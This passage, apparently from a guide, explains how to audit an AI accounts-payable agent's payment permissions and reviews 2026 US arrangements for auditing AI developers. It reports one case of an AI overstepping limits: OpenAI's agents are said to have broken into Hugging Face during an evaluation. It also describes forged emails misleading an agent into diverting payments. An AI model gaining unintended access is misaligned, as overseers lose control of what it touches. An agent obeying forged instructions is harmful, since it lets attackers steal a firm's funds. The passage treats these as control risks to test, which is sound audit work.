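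Auditors of private American companies use a separate standard, but the definitions in O'Reilly's guide to it, *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, are almost the same.

### Rating the five findings

Suppose the invented firm is a listed company and its financial auditor treats errors above $500,000 as material. The grades below are judgements, and another auditor might reasonably raise or lower one of them.

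| Finding | How long it lasted | What it made possible | Other controls | Grade alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved the change vendor record tool | 120 days | Payments to a false account | Until 20 April, somebody else released the money | Significant deficiency |
| Approval of the release payment tool came late | 7 days | Payments that nobody had decided to let the agent make | A later check of all 84 payments against invoices | Deficiency |
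| The agent could change bank details and release payments | 72 days | Theft by misleading one agent | Human approval, but only above $5,000 | Significant deficiency |
| Human approvals were weak | The whole period | Large wrong payments | The payment service requires an approval but can't make anyone read the request | Significant deficiency |
| Nobody reviewed the new model | 30 days | Worse handling of misleading emails | Fixed limits in the payment service | Deficiency |

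A few exceptions don't always make a control ineffective, because the PCAOB doesn't expect controls to work without any deviation. But its definition of a deficiency includes a control operated by someone without the necessary authority. In one of the two failed approvals in the auditor's sample, the approver lacked that authority.

The findings are more serious together because each removes a check that would have limited the harm from another. Suppose a forged email has a 5% chance of misleading whoever changes the bank details and a 5% chance of misleading whoever releases the payment. If two people do these jobs and their mistakes are independent, the theft succeeds 0.25% of the time. If one agent does both jobs and a single mistake leads it through both steps, the theft succeeds about 5% of the time, 20 times as often. The weak approvals reduce the protection for payments above $5,000.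 From 1 June, nobody at the firm knew whether the new model was easier to mislead than the old one.

The potential loss is also large enough. A hundred misdirected payments of $5,000 would total $500,000, and during the period the agent released about 900 payments that needed no approval. The accounts would also be wrong, because they would show debts to suppliers as paid when the firm still owed the money.

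The auditor then considers compensating controls, which are other controls that might limit the damage. The PCAOB gives credit for a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. Comparing the payment records with the bank statement would not detect these thefts, because the amounts would match. Suppliers would complain about unpaid invoices, but perhaps not for a month or more.

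Together, the five findings are therefore a material weakness, although none of them is one alone. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider deficiencies together when they affect the same financial statement account. The auditor might have given a less severe rating if the payment service had held every payment to a newly changed bank account until a person had phoned the supplier.

### One finding in full

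A written finding has five parts. Suppose the auditor has established that the firm's agent platform accepts a new tool without an approval number, and that its approval form covers one tool at a time. The finding on the conflict of duties could then read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The agent's payment credential may draft and release payments from the supplier account and do nothing else. The firm agreed to this test before the audit began. |
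| Condition | From 3 March to 30 June 2026, the credential also allowed the agent to change suppliers' bank details. From 20 April, the agent could release payments too. The auditor searched the ticket system, the change log and the approvers' mail and found no approval for the first power. |
| Cause | The agent platform accepts new tools without an approval number. The approval form doesn't ask which tools the agent already has. |
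| Effect | For 72 days, one misleading email could have diverted payments of up to $5,000 each, with no limit on the total and no human decision. The auditor confirmed every changed account with the supplier and found no loss. |
| Remedy | Within a week, the head of accounts payable removes the permission to change vendor records and gives that work to someone who can't release payments. Within two months, the platform's owner makes it refuse tools without an approval number and adds the agent's existing tools to the form. |

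The criterion for this finding is the least-privilege test, because the firm had agreed to it. Separation of duties explains why the fault matters, but the firm could argue that this rule applies only to people.

The remedy has two parts because removing the permission would fix only this agent. If the platform still accepted tools without approval, the same fault could appear in another agent. To close the finding, the auditor checks that the payment service refuses a change of bank details requested with the credential, and that the platform refuses a tool added without an approval number.

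### What an opinion can claim

An auditor's opinion is a formal conclusion that other people may rely on, so it has to state what kind of claim it makes.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The controls were well designed on a certain date | The rules and configuration on that date, and one payment followed from start to finish | Whether the controls worked on other days |
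| The controls worked throughout a period | Tests of calls, approvals and changes from across the period | Anything before or after the period |
| Continuous monitoring worked | Tests of the monitoring software, its inputs and the response to its alerts | Anything the software doesn't receive or check |

The opinion under the PCAOB's standard combines the first two. It applies to a single date, usually the end of the financial year, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls had been working for long enough before then. A firm could therefore fix its faults in August and receive a clean opinion for 31 December. That opinion would be correct, but it would not cover the 84 payments in April.

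The accounts-payable auditor could write, "The firm's controls over the agent's authority to make payments did not work effectively between 1 January and 30 June 2026." The auditor can't add that there were no other faults. Even in a full financial audit, the PCAOB forbids auditors from reporting that they noted no lesser deficiencies, because they aren't required to search for all of them.

Continuous monitoring is normally the firm's own control, so a dashboard that shows no violations is only the firm's claim about itself. A program might check every payment against the $5,000 rule within seconds, but it would miss a payment made through a route it doesn't monitor. An auditor can give an opinion on how well the program worked.

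The PCAOB allows an auditor to rely on an earlier test of an entirely automated control if the control hasn't changed and the firm's controls over program changes and access still work. This approach suits a fixed payment limit but not a check that depends on a language model.

### What the report must tell its readers

An opinion on the accounts-payable agent needs a list of exclusions beside it, where readers will see them:

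- **Other agents.** The auditor knows of 20 agents but tested the payment controls of only one.
- **The model.** The auditor didn't examine how its developer trained it or any tools that run on the developer's servers.
- **Test conditions.** Some tests used a copy of the system in July, with the model that the firm was running then.
- **Attacks.** The tests covered a limited number of attacks, and a real attacker may try others.
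- **Missing records.** The auditor couldn't examine records that the firm had deleted or never created.
- **Later changes.** The opinion doesn't cover anything that changed after 30 June.

Exclusions that both sides agreed at the start are different from a refusal to provide evidence. If the firm won't hand over the payment log, the auditor can't simply add the log to the list of exclusions. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor whose work has been restricted must either withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

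### Who does the audit, and what they can see

Internal auditors know the firm's systems and can repeat the audit every month, but they work for the firm. Outside auditors are more independent, though the audited firm usually chooses and pays them. No one who designed the controls or approved the agent's tools should carry out the audit, because they would be judging their own decisions.

An outside auditor can use other people's work after assessing their competence and objectivity. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use work from people with little objectivity, however competent they are. That is a good reason for caution with a vendor's assessment of its own product, since the vendor may know the product better than anyone but also wants to sell it. The vendor's test results can show an auditor where to look, but the auditor should repeat the important tests. The auditor should also do more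 of the testing personally when a control is riskier.

A customer that uses a hosted agent may be unable to see its prompts, code or internal logs. The PCAOB's rules for outside services suggest three ways to get evidence:

1. Get a report from an independent auditor who has tested the vendor's controls.
2. Test the customer's own checks on the service, such as a comparison of the agent's payments with approved invoices.
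3. Test the controls at the vendor, if the vendor allows it.

A report that only describes the vendor's controls is not evidence that they worked. If the report includes tests, the auditor checks which service and period they covered. A report that ends on 31 March does not cover April, May and June of the accounts-payable audit, so the auditor has to ask what changed in those months. Such reports may also assume that the customer does certain things itself, such as removing former employees' accounts, and the auditor has to check that it did.

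The customer can still learn a lot without access to the vendor's systems. The payment service belongs to another company, and its records show which credential released each payment. The customer can also limit what that credential can do. If neither the vendor's report nor the customer's records show who gave the agent a tool, the auditor should report the grant as unproven.

ISACA recommends that firms whose agents can influence financial reporting decide in advance how long to keep evidence, how often to test the controls, and whom to tell about a serious failure. It is easier to put these terms into a vendor's contract before signing than to ask for them during an audit.

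### New arrangements for auditing AI developers

In 2026, two American states and the White House introduced arrangements for outside audits of AI. Two of the three concern developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, so they would not apply to a firm that only uses an agent to pay suppliers, but they may matter for the agents those developers use in their own work.

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A first violation of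 the Act carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risks from its internal use of frontier models. An audit of compliance should therefore cover internal agents where they could contribute to a catastrophe. The summary doesn't mention tool permissions, so what the auditor can test will depend largely on what each developer promises. A promise of least privilege for internal agents gives the auditor much more to test than a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

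California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must avoid financial and other interests that could impair their independence, and they can't seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have also barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

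The digest lists duties for auditors but no requirement that developers have an audit, and it doesn't mention agents' permissions. The law therefore affects those permissions only if another law or a contract brings them into an audit. CIO Dive reports that the governor simultaneously signed a companion law, SB 813, on how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a one-page commitment. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

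The accord comes closest to addressing agents' permissions. Its first layer includes controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and it covers training as well as deployment. OpenAI's agents gained this kind of access when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But intended access can still be too broad. If a manager knowingly gave an internal agent an administrator's account, the agent's use of it might comply with the accord and still fail a least-privilege test. The quoted text also doesn't require a record of who granted each tool.

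National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Some audit firms want more rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and an auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both work in the business they want regulated, but the gap they describe is real.

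| Arrangement | Does it require an outside audit? | Does it reach the permissions of a developer's internal agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers from 2028 | Probably, where they bear on catastrophic risk and the developer's framework covers them |
| California AB 1405 | No. It regulates those who carry out covered audits | Not by itself |
| White House accord | It is a voluntary commitment | Partly, through controls on unintended access |

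According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later told the White House, on 3 December, that they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If those standards require a dated approval for every tool given to an internal agent, an outside auditor could test a developer's agents in much the same way as the accounts-payable agent.
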